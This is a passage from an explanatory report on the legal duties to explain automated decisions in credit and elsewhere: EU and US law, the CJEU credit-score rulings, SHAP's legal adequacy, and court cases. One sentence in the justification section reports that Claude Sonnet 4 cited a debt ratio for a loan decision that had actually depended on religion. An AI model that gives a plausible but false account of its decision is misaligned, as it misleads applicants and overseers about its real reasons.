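The Rashomon effect suggests that such models will often exist, because equally accurate models can make mistakes about different people. Suppose 4,000 women and 4,000 men would repay a loan. One model wrongly refuses 480 of the women (12%) and 240 of the men (6%). Another wrongly refuses 360 of each (9%), so both wrongly refuse 720 people. If they also make the same number of mistakes about people who would default, they are equally accurate, and a developer who looks only at accuracy might pick either.

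The lender searches for a better model by training many candidates with different settings, inputs and random starts, and keeping those whose accuracy is close to the best. It then compares their results for each group and checks its choice on fresh data, because the smallest gap between groups among hundreds of candidates may be due to chance in the data used to compare them.

The most a search can achieve depends on how noisy the outcomes are. As calculated earlier for simple models, giving up one percentage point of accuracy lets a model differ from the best rule on 2.5% of cases at a noise level of 30%, and on 10% at 45%. With 10,000 applicants, half of them women, a difference of 2.5% is 250 decisions. If 125 women gain approval and 125 men lose it, the gap in approval rates shrinks by 5 percentage points. A difference of 10% could shrink it by as much as 20 points. Both reductions are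 upper limits, and the men who lose approval may reasonably object.

The heart-attack study didn't carry out such a search, but it found the kind of difference a search might reveal. The EBM and XGBoost were equally accurate on average. On one split of the data, the gap in detection between racial and ethnic groups was 0.243 for the EBM and 0.184 for XGBoost, so the black box was less discriminatory. The difference could be an accident of that split, and separate thresholds reduced both gaps to 0.082. But a hospital that chose the EBM because it was interpretable, and didn't compare results by race, would not have known that XGBoost might miss fewer cases in the worst-served group.

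## What explanations does the law require?

Lenders in both the European Union and the United States owe explanations to people they refuse. An American lender has to state its main reasons for refusing, whether a person or a computer made the decision. In the EU, a person can ask how an automated system used their data to reach a result, and the organisation has to answer in terms they can understand. None of these laws requires a lender to use an interpretable model.

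### The text of the GDPR

The GDPR has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

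Under Article 15(1)(h), anyone can ask an organisation whether it makes automated decisions of this kind about them. If it does, it must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the decisions' significance and likely consequences for that person. Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to provide the same information, without being asked, when it obtains their data.

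None of these articles mentions a right to an explanation. Recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards. Courts use recitals to interpret a regulation, but a recital can't create a duty by itself.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

Goodman and Flaxman started the argument in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016). They predicted that the GDPR would in effect let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them, and that this would be a serious problem for users of complex models.

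Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*. They argued that the GDPR guaranteed only an account of how a system works in general, not of why it reached a particular decision. Recital 71 mentions an explanation, but Article 22 leaves it out, and the legislators had considered stronger wording and dropped it. Articles 13 and 14 apply when an organisation obtains the data, before there is any decision to explain. Article 15 uses the same words, so Wachter and colleagues thought it probably required no more. On this reading, a lender could tell every applicant that it considers income and payment history without telling any of them how these affected their own application.

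Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that the information must be meaningful to the person who asks for it and must help them contest the decision. They also doubted that the two kinds of account could be separated. An applicant who knows the example lender's original formula and what the lender has recorded about them can calculate their score and see where every point came from.

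The argument went on for years because the text supports both sides. It took two cases about credit scores to settle the main point.

### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that estimates how likely people are to repay and sells the estimates to banks and other businesses. A woman called OQ in the court papers was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked the company for her data and asked it to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because its customers decided whom to lend to.

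That defence would have left her with nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but said it hadn't made a decision that it could be asked to explain. The bank, which had made the decision, generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), closed this gap in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA judgment. The court considered the three conditions in Article 22. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The effect on OQ was significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, a low score leads banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Calculating the score therefore counts as an automated decision when the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it.

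A credit agency in that position must give people the information in Article 15(1)(h). It also needs one of the three exceptions to produce the score, because the CJEU treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects. The German court seriously doubted that German law provided an exception, because the relevant statute regulates the use of scores but not their creation.

The Court set no percentage for "strongly". If a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants below its cut-off, the score almost certainly falls under Article 22. If its staff approve 40 of them after looking at their income and savings, that is much less clear. So a score's legal status depends partly on how loan officers use it, and a bank can't avoid Article 22 simply by having an employee sign the refusal letter.

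### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the explanation must contain

In the second case, a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic. The agency went to court, citing trade secrets, and lost in 2019. It had told CK little except that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". When she tried to enforce the ruling, the City of Vienna decided that the agency had already done enough.

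The Viennese court that heard her next challenge appointed an expert, who drew up a list of what she needed:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth and address
- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that it was telling the truth. There was reason to doubt it, because the information she had received showed very good credit standing, yet the operator had refused her a €10 contract.

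In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. The Court relied on Recital 71 and on the purpose of the information, which is to help people contest a decision under Article 22. They can't do that properly if they don't understand the reasons for the decision. The right covers both kinds of explanation that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had distinguished, so their narrower reading is no longer good law.

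The organisation must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form. In ISO/IEC's terms, the law requires a rationale, so a plausible justification that played no part in the decision is not enough. The person must be able to understand which of their data the organisation used. The organisation must provide this explanation even if its model is complicated.

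Handing over the algorithm doesn't by itself satisfy the duty. The CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The ruling went against much of the expert's list, which would have been more useful to a statistician than to the average phone customer. But the Court ruled out only the "mere communication" of a formula, so an organisation could presumably attach one to a plain-language explanation.

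The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The Court left the national court to decide whether this would be enough for CK.

A counterfactual can hide a clerical error, as it did for the applicant whose lender had wrongly recorded a missed payment. The CJEU dealt with that problem separately, through the general right in Article 15 to see one's personal data. People can use this right to check that their data is accurate, and it doesn't depend on the right to an explanation. An applicant who suspects a mistake should therefore ask for both the data and an explanation.

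### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a rule, because access and secrecy must be weighed against each other in each case, and a country can't decide the result in advance.

An organisation that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret, or somebody else's personal data, must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. That body, rather than the organisation, then weighs the interests and decides how much, if anything, the person may see. It can also compare the explanation with the real formula, which a refused customer can't do. The procedure takes time, though, and CK had already spent years in court over her phone contract.

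### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to the EU's rules on data and AI. One of its bills would rewrite the opening of Article 22 to list the cases in which organisations may make automated decisions, replacing the right not to be subject to them. It would also make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would make the contract exception easier for lenders to use.

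The same bill would let organisations refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. This could affect applicants who want an explanation mainly as evidence for a lawsuit. The bill would not delete the words in Article 15(1)(h) that the right to an explanation is based on.

The AI half of the package became law first, as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It doesn't amend the GDPR, so Article 22 keeps the wording that the CJEU interpreted unless legislators also adopt the data bill.

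### The Consumer Credit Directive

Since 20 November 2026, Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive has given consumers a more specific right when a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether they can repay. They can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and any refusal.

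Article 18(8) applies even if the decision isn't solely automated, so a lender can't avoid it by showing that an employee considered the application carefully. The lender also has to explain the assessment even if it bought the score from an agency, so it will need to get enough information from the agency to do so.

The directive mostly covers consumer loans of up to €100,000 and excludes mortgages. Unlike the GDPR, it takes effect through national legislation, so the exact procedure and penalties vary by country.

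### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act is mainly a product-safety law, which places duties on the companies that build and use AI systems. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion on the duty to explain that Austria's social affairs ministry published, describes Article 86 as the only true individual right in the Act. The European Parliament added the article late in the negotiations.

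Article 86 covers most of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment, school admissions, public benefits, credit scoring, and life and health insurance. The organisation that uses the system (the deployer) must give the person affected "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. This duty applies only when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

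Suppose an employer uses AI to rank 200 applicants, and a manager carefully reads the top 50 applications before choosing whom to interview. The manager's review may take the decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but Article 86 of the AI Act requires only that the employer decided "on the basis of" the system's output. Wendehorst and Dorffner conclude that this phrase covers any use that could materially influence the result. They concede that the SCHUFA judgment removed much of the need for a separate right, but argue that legislators must have meant Article 86 to add something.

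Article 86 may add very little for credit. It applies only "to the extent" that other EU law doesn't already provide the right to an explanation, and Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive therefore displaces it. That argument is convincing for ordinary consumer loans, but Article 86 could still help a mortgage applicant whom the directive doesn't cover.

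### Does Article 86 already apply?

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The AI omnibus postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, those listed in Annex III, to 2 December 2027. But the amended Article 113, which sets the timetable, postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the general starting date still applies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows that date unchanged.

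In practice, a rejected job applicant probably can't use Article 86 yet, because it applies to a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and Article 6(2), the rule that classifies the listed systems as high-risk, has been postponed. Someone could argue that the list in Annex III is clear enough without the classification rule.

The amended Article 111 is harder to get around. If a high-risk system was on the market before the high-risk rules start in December 2027, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Every system in use today was on the market before then. Read literally, Article 111 exempts all of their users from Article 86 for now, and many for much longer.

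The exemption also covers later copies of a system. According to the recitals, it depends on when the first unit of a given type and model reached the market. If a company first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 and does not change its design, an employer who buys it in 2029 may owe rejected applicants no explanation under Article 86. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

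### Adverse action notices in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to explain why they refuse credit. Congress added this duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending, partly because a lender that must state its reasons will find it harder to discriminate. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now administers.

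A lender generally must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that either gives its reasons or tells the applicant that they can ask for them within 60 days. Lenders must also send this notice when they close an account or make its terms worse, with some exceptions.

The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Under Regulation B, it is not enough for a lender to say "you failed to achieve a qualifying score" or to refer to internal policy. A lender that used a scoring system can cite only factors that the system scored, and it can't leave out a principal reason because it is embarrassing. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

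The commentary also describes two ways of picking the reasons from a score. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. Take the applicant with 10 points for income and −30 for a missed payment, and suppose these are the averages:

| Comparison group | Average points for income | Average points for missed payments | Applicant's shortfall on income | Applicant's shortfall on missed payments |
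|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who just passed | 20 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| All applicants | 60 | −15 | 50 | 15 |

The missed payment is the main reason under the first method, and income is the main reason under the second. The methods differ in their choice of reference, which also changes SHAP values, and the regulator accepts either answer. With only two factors, the lender would list both, but with 27 factors and room for four reasons, two lenders using the same formula could send the same person different lists.

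An adverse action notice can be very short. The commentary allows a lender to write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had lived there for too short a time. The lender also doesn't have to say what would have changed the decision, though a European court may expect this. But the American duty applies however much of the decision was automated, and it also protects businesses that apply for credit.

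### The CFPB's circulars on complex algorithms

The CFPB's 2022 circular *Adverse Action Notification Requirements in Connection with Credit Decisions Based on Complex Algorithms* took the position that it is no defence for a lender to say its model is too complex to understand. A lender that can't identify the specific reasons for refusing credit can't lawfully use the model for that decision.

A second circular, in 2023, dealt with the sample form in Regulation B, which lists common reasons for lenders to tick. A lender can't pick the nearest item if the real reason isn't listed. If a model rejects an applicant because of their profession, giving "insufficient income" as the reason would probably be unlawful. A lender that cuts a credit limit because of where the customer shops would likely have to describe that behaviour more precisely than "purchasing history".

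These circulars are weaker than the rules they interpret. The CFPB can withdraw guidance without the process needed to change a regulation, and in May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. But the duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so lenders would owe those reasons even without the circulars. Neither text contains an exception for complicated models.

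### Colorado and California

American states have tried to require explanations for more than credit decisions. Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered decisions in which AI was a substantial factor, in jobs, housing, education, insurance, health care and lending. If a decision went against someone, whoever deployed the AI would have to state the principal reasons, how and how much the AI contributed, and what data it used. The person could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

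Those duties were due to start in February 2026, but the legislature postponed them to 30 June 2026, and state politicians were still working on a rewrite that year. The 2024 text is therefore a good record of what Colorado set out to require, but not a reliable guide to what companies there must do now.

California's privacy regulator instead issued regulations under the state's consumer privacy law. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions must tell people beforehand and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. After a decision, a person can ask why the business used the technology, what logic it followed and what the outcome was in their own case. The business doesn't have to reveal trade secrets.

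The regulations apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business falls outside them if a person knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The underlying privacy law also exempts much of the data that banks hold under federal financial privacy rules. A Californian who is refused a loan will therefore usually learn more from the adverse action notice.

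### The duties compared

| Law | Who owes the explanation | To whom | About what | Sanction | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The organisation that makes the automated decision, including a scoring agency if others rely strongly on its score | The person concerned, on request | How the system used their data to reach the result | Fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; compensation | May 2018 |
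| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | The consumer, on request | The credit assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing | Set by each country | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer of a high-risk system | The person affected | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Set by each country | 2 August 2026 on paper; probably not before 2 December 2027 in practice |
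| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | The lender | The applicant, automatically or on request | The specific principal reasons | Actual damages, plus punitive damages of up to $10,000 in an individual case | 1970s |
| Colorado AI Act, as passed in 2024 | The deployer | The consumer, after an adverse decision | The principal reasons, the AI's contribution and the data used | Civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, which only the attorney general can seek | Postponed to 30 June 2026, with a rewrite under discussion |
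| California privacy regulations | The business using the technology | The consumer, on request | The purpose, logic and outcome | Penalties of $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if intentional, before inflation adjustments | 1 January 2027 |

The sanction for breaching Article 86 is less certain than the sanction for breaching the GDPR. Article 86 isn't among the duties that carry the AI Act's largest fines for companies. The European Union has now told member states to set penalties for any infringement of the Act, but those penalties can be as mild as a warning.

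Credit applicants have the strongest rights to an explanation in both the US and the EU. US federal law gives job applicants no general right to reasons when an algorithm rejects them. In the EU, a rejected applicant can use the GDPR if the decision was solely automated or if the employer relied strongly enough on a score. If a manager made a real choice with the algorithm's help, the applicant may have to wait for Article 86 of the AI Act to take effect, and even then it may not apply if the employer's software is too old.

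## Do explanations satisfy courts and regulators, or reduce liability?

Organisations that explained nothing have paid fines and lost in court, especially in Europe. There is much less evidence that output from SHAP or a similar method would satisfy a judge, or that giving people explanations lowers an organisation's total liability. An explanation can prevent a complaint, but it can also give a complainant the evidence they need to win.

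### What legal experts made of real explanations

*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) tested explanation methods on lawyers instead of computer scientists. The researchers approached about 30 specialists in EU data protection law. Nine completed a questionnaire, and the researchers also held six interviews of about half an hour each. In the questionnaire, the experts played the part of in-house legal adviser to a bank that had used a random forest with an accuracy of 81.5% to refuse two customers, only one of whom was actually a bad risk.

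Everyone saw a global SHAP chart, which ranks the model's inputs by average importance. Each expert also saw two of three local explanations. The three were SHAP values for the customer, counterfactuals from DiCE, and a pair of rules from the LORE method, one for why the model refused the customer and one for what would have reversed the refusal.

| Explanation | Experts who judged it | Clear to an average customer? | Enough to contest the decision? | Enough to check that it was lawful and fair? |
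|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | 9 | No | No | No |
| Local SHAP | 8 | Evenly split | Evenly split | No |
| DiCE | 6 | Mostly no | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE | 4 | Evenly split | No, or unsure | Opinions varied |

The researchers could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. Several experts struggled to understand the explanations, including one who had read papers on the subject. Another expert thought DiCE would please customers because it showed them how to improve their chances, but couldn't see how it would help anyone assess whether the bank had discriminated.

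With nine participants, the study can't show what most lawyers think, let alone what a court would decide. The researchers also assumed that the bank had not manipulated its explanations. Even so, the last column suggests that installing a SHAP package may not be enough for a bank to meet its legal duties. None of these explanations contains the law that the decision has to comply with, so a lawyer would need much more information to judge whether the refusal was legal.

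### A ranking that puts SHAP first

Sovrano and colleagues reached a more favourable verdict on SHAP when they scored ten explanation methods against the EU's AI Act. They worked out which technical properties each article seems to demand, rated every method from 1 to 5 on those properties, and combined the ratings into a score of at most 1. For Article 86, the Act's right to an explanation, their ratings and weights produce these results:

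| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also ranked first for the articles on technical documentation and on information for organisations that use a system. The ranking barely changed under different legal weights.

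The scores look more exact than they are. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers revised every one by comparing methods in the literature. They warn that a high score doesn't prove compliance. A method rated worst on every criterion would still score 0.20, because the scale starts at 1. SHAP's perfect mark for faithfulness is hard to reconcile with the proof by Günther and colleagues that SHAP can be uninformative about complex models.

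The ranking and the lawyers' assessment of SHAP differ mainly because they cover different things. Sovrano and colleagues rated what a method extracts from a model and deliberately left out how an organisation presents it. But Article 86 requires explanations to be "clear and meaningful", and the lawyers found the charts neither. A bank could use SHAP to find the reasons for a refusal and still have to explain them in ordinary sentences.

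*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024), a paper by computer scientists and lawyers, examines several areas of European and German law, including data protection, product liability and the duties of company directors. It concludes that each area requires explanations with different properties, and that existing methods don't fully meet the requirements of any area. Two of the main shortcomings are that the explanations may be incorrect and that the methods rarely indicate how confident anyone should be in them. One standard SHAP report is unlikely to serve both a refused borrower, who needs grounds for contesting a decision, and a director relying on an AI's advice to buy a company, who needs to know whether that advice is sound.

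### When the explainer is also the opponent

A bank that explains a refusal to a customer may later have to defend the decision against that customer, so it would prefer an explanation that is hard to contest. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call this an adversarial context. In a cooperative context, such as a team debugging its own model, everyone wants the most accurate explanation available.

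The bank can get the explanation it wants without lying. Bordt and colleagues list four things it can choose: the explanation method, the method's settings, the exact shape of the model's decision boundary, and the reference data. They applied four methods to the same prediction by a model that used 12 facts about a person to predict their income. One version of SHAP gave the first input a large share of the credit for the prediction, while DiCE ranked the ninth as most important.

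The choice of reference data can remove an embarrassing factor from an explanation. Suppose a lender deducts 20 points from everyone in a certain postcode. If it compares a refused applicant with people from all over the country, SHAP attributes −20 to the postcode. If it compares them with successful applicants from the same postcode, SHAP attributes zero because everyone in the comparison shares that postcode, and an auditor who recalculated the figures would find no mistake.

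A regulator could fix the method and the reference group in advance, but the lender would still control the model. If the regulator demanded the model itself, it could test the decisions directly and would hardly need the lender's explanation. Bordt and colleagues conclude that anyone unwilling to allow the operator this discretion should insist on an interpretable or otherwise constrained model.

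Their argument is strong for credit and employment, where the two sides' interests often conflict, but it doesn't rule out post-hoc methods elsewhere. In *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026) studied a system under development that predicts how long intensive-care patients will stay, so that staff can decide whom to move when beds run out. They argue that explanations can help a hospital meet the AI Act's duties on transparency and human oversight, although the hospital would also need risk management and legal assessment. The hospital and the system's developer both want staff to notice bad predictions, so this context is much closer to a cooperative one. It would become adversarial if a patient who was moved too early sued.

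### Justification instead of explanation

Górski thinks technical explanations don't give consumers and courts the kind of explanation they need. When a judge decides a case, people want the facts, the relevant law and an argument connecting them, not a record of the judge's brain activity. Philosophers call the process of reaching a conclusion the context of discovery, and the reasons offered to support it the context of justification. Górski argues that explanation methods describe the first, while a refused borrower needs the second. A bank that relies on a credit agency should therefore do more than report the score, just as a judge can't decide a case merely by noting that an expert had an opinion.

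European administrations already have to give all the factual and legal grounds for a decision, partly so that a court can check its legality, according to *Impact of Legal Requirements on Explainability in Machine Learning* (Bibal, Lognoul and colleagues, 2020). Some explanation techniques pick out the passages behind a model's classification of human-rights cases, but lawyers may disagree that those passages count as reasons, as the title of *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026) indicates.

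Even a perfectly faithful explanation doesn't justify a decision by itself. A lender might truthfully say, "We deducted 20 points for your postcode," but that doesn't show that it was entitled to deduct them. To justify the deduction, the lender would have to show that the postcode is relevant to repayment and that using it doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

Górski suggests that language models could write justifications, with a layer of logical rules to limit their mistakes. But a justification can be convincing even if it has nothing to do with the decision. In the loan experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 cited a debt ratio for a decision that had depended on religion. Since EU law requires a true account of how the lender reached its decision, the lender needs both that account and an argument that the decision was lawful.

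In *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) favour systems that build the decision and its explanation together. One rule might support the claimant, another the defendant, and a third would settle which takes priority. A lawyer can challenge any of these rules, so the output resembles a legal dispute much more than a bar chart does. The rules explain the decision faithfully only if the system really decides by weighing them. Prajescu and Confalonieri acknowledge that researchers still have to test the approach in real courts.

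### Secret scores in American courts

In *State v. Loomis*, Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. The judge mentioned his COMPAS scores, which rated him a high risk, when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis wanted to know how COMPAS had produced that rating. He argued that he could not check whether the scores were accurate because the formula was secret, and that the tool improperly took his sex into account.

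The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence in 2016. It reasoned that he could check the public records and questionnaire answers that went into the scores, even though he couldn't see how COMPAS combined them. The court also ruled that a score can't determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, that judges must give independent reasons for the sentence, and that the report containing the score must warn that the scoring method is secret.

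An explanation of the score probably wouldn't have shortened Loomis's sentence, because the trial judge said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Proving that the tool used sex wouldn't have helped Loomis either, because the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that using sex could make the predictions more accurate. In Górski's terms, the court upheld the sentence because there was a separate justification for it.

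The Houston Independent School District rated teachers with a formula that estimated how much they had improved their pupils' test results, and it could dismiss those with low scores. The software company SAS treated the formula as a trade secret. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal magistrate judge allowed the teachers' procedural due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that the district had calculated their scores correctly. He rejected their argument that the formula was too irrational to use at all.

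Feature attributions would not have solved this problem, because if a clerk had entered the wrong test results, SHAP would only have shown how much each input contributed to the wrong score. The teachers needed the data and enough of the formula to repeat the calculation. Their own expert had failed to repeat it, despite having more access than any teacher would get. The district settled later that year. It agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify, and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs.

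The cases differ in how much the decision depended on the score. Loomis's judge had other grounds for the sentence, whereas a teacher could lose their job because of a low score alone. An organisation that bases a decision solely on an unexplained score therefore takes a bigger legal risk than one that also weighs other genuine evidence.

People can also sue without first receiving an explanation. Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed his age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. In January 2026 job applicants sued another company, Eightfold, for keeping its applicant scores hidden. They argue that the scores are consumer reports, which they would have a legal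 right to see and dispute. Neither the ruling nor the Eightfold lawsuit decides whether the software was unfair, but withholding an explanation did not keep Mobley's claim out of court.

### European rulings and fines

The Dutch government lost its SyRI surveillance programme partly because it wouldn't explain how the system worked. SyRI combined data from many public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The state refused to disclose the risk model and its indicators because it said fraudsters would adapt. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life. Without the model, the court couldn't verify the state's claims about it or check whether it discriminated against poorer neighbourhoods or people with a migration background.

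More openness would have removed one of the court's main objections to SyRI, but the court might still have ruled against it. The court was also concerned about weak safeguards and the amount of data the law let the government combine, and sending an explanation to each person flagged would not have fixed either problem.

A truthful explanation would have been far more damaging to the tax authority in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which involved a different system. The authority used a model to flag possible fraud and demanded money back from families. Prajescu and Confalonieri report that the model was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality. In 2021 the Dutch data protection regulator fined the authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. If parents had learned early that their nationality counted against them, they would have had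 strong evidence for a claim, and the authority might have had to stop years sooner.

Drivers for Uber and Ola went to court to get explanations. Uber had deactivated some drivers' accounts for alleged fraud without telling them exactly what they were accused of doing, and Ola used automated systems to deduct money from drivers' pay and assign them fraud scores. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Ola to explain its deductions but largely sided with Uber, which said that employees had reviewed the deactivations. The court of appeal reversed much of this in April 2023. It found that Uber's human review had been little more than symbolic and that the company hadn't shown why trade secrets should outweigh the drivers' right to information.

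Uber still didn't explain enough, so in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay about €584,000 in penalties over the cases of two drivers. A proper explanation would have prevented those penalties, but the drivers might still not have got their accounts back if it had shown that they had committed fraud.

National courts have disagreed about how much detail people should get. Górski reads one of the Amsterdam appeal rulings as requiring only the general weights of the factors, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court as taking a similar approach. Courts also tended to reject requests for enough information to recalculate a score. General weights alone look inadequate since the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment, which also requires an explanation of the individual result.

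Regulators have fined lenders for much the same failure. In 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 after it automatically rejected a credit card application from a customer with a good credit record and a high, regular income. When the customer asked why, the bank described its scoring only in general terms and wouldn't give the reasons for the refusal. Górski credits the Berlin authority with being the first to require a justification for automated decisions. In 2025, after the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 for not adequately explaining automated credit card refusals to several customers with good credit.

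SCHUFA, the credit agency in the earlier EU case, chose to simplify its model. In 2025 it announced a new score, based on 12 criteria, that consumers would be able to calculate themselves. SCHUFA had been under legal and public pressure for years, so the change can't be attributed to any one judgment. But a points score that people can calculate is much easier to defend under these rulings than a secret formula explained with a SHAP chart.

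### Mock jurors and doctors who use AI

Court rulings on missing explanations don't show how a jury would treat a doctor who received an explanation. Researchers have begun to study juries by asking members of the public to judge invented malpractice cases. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults stories about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice. When the AI recommended standard care, doctors who accepted its advice faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting its advice didn't protect doctors in a similar way.

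In a later experiment, participants judged whether radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer were liable. AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, reports that 1,334 American adults took part. The table shows the share of participants who held the radiologist liable, combining AZmed's figures with those in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

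| Case | The AI missed it too | The AI had flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Brain bleed, participants told the AI's error rate | about 33% | 48.8% |
| Lung cancer | 63.5% | 78.7% |

Doctors therefore take a legal risk when they use an AI that catches what they miss. Telling participants how often the AI is wrong reduced that risk by 24 percentage points in the brain-bleed case. They learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, which gave the radiologist a plausible reason for ignoring one. It isn't an especially strong reason, because the other half were real, and a radiologist who ignored every alarm would miss many brain bleeds.

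*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up with 282 participants, varied how the radiologist worked while the AI always flagged the bleed. About 75% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with about 53% when the radiologist had looked both before and after. Penn State, one of the universities involved, announced the paper's publication in *Nature Health* in March 2026.

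None of these three experiments tested the effect of an explanation. The protection in the second experiment came from the AI's error rate, which describes its accuracy across many patients, not why it flagged this scan. An explanation could plausibly help either side. Jurors might find it harder to forgive a radiologist who ignored the AI if it had highlighted the exact spot where the patient was bleeding. If the AI had instead highlighted a hospital tag in the corner of the image, rejecting its advice would look sensible.

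Researchers could test this by showing some jurors a correct highlight, some an irrelevant one and some only the AI's alarm, with the rest of the story unchanged. They would also need a version in which the doctor follows bad advice, since a persuasive but wrong explanation might make that mistake look more reasonable. Real juries hear experts and deliberate together, so even a good experiment would only roughly predict verdicts.

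### When an explanation becomes evidence

An explanation can give claimants information they need to make their case. In 2025 the student lender Earnest paid $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general about its lending practices. One allegation was that its model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, and that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. If a lender names that input in its explanations, every refused applicant knows what to investigate first.

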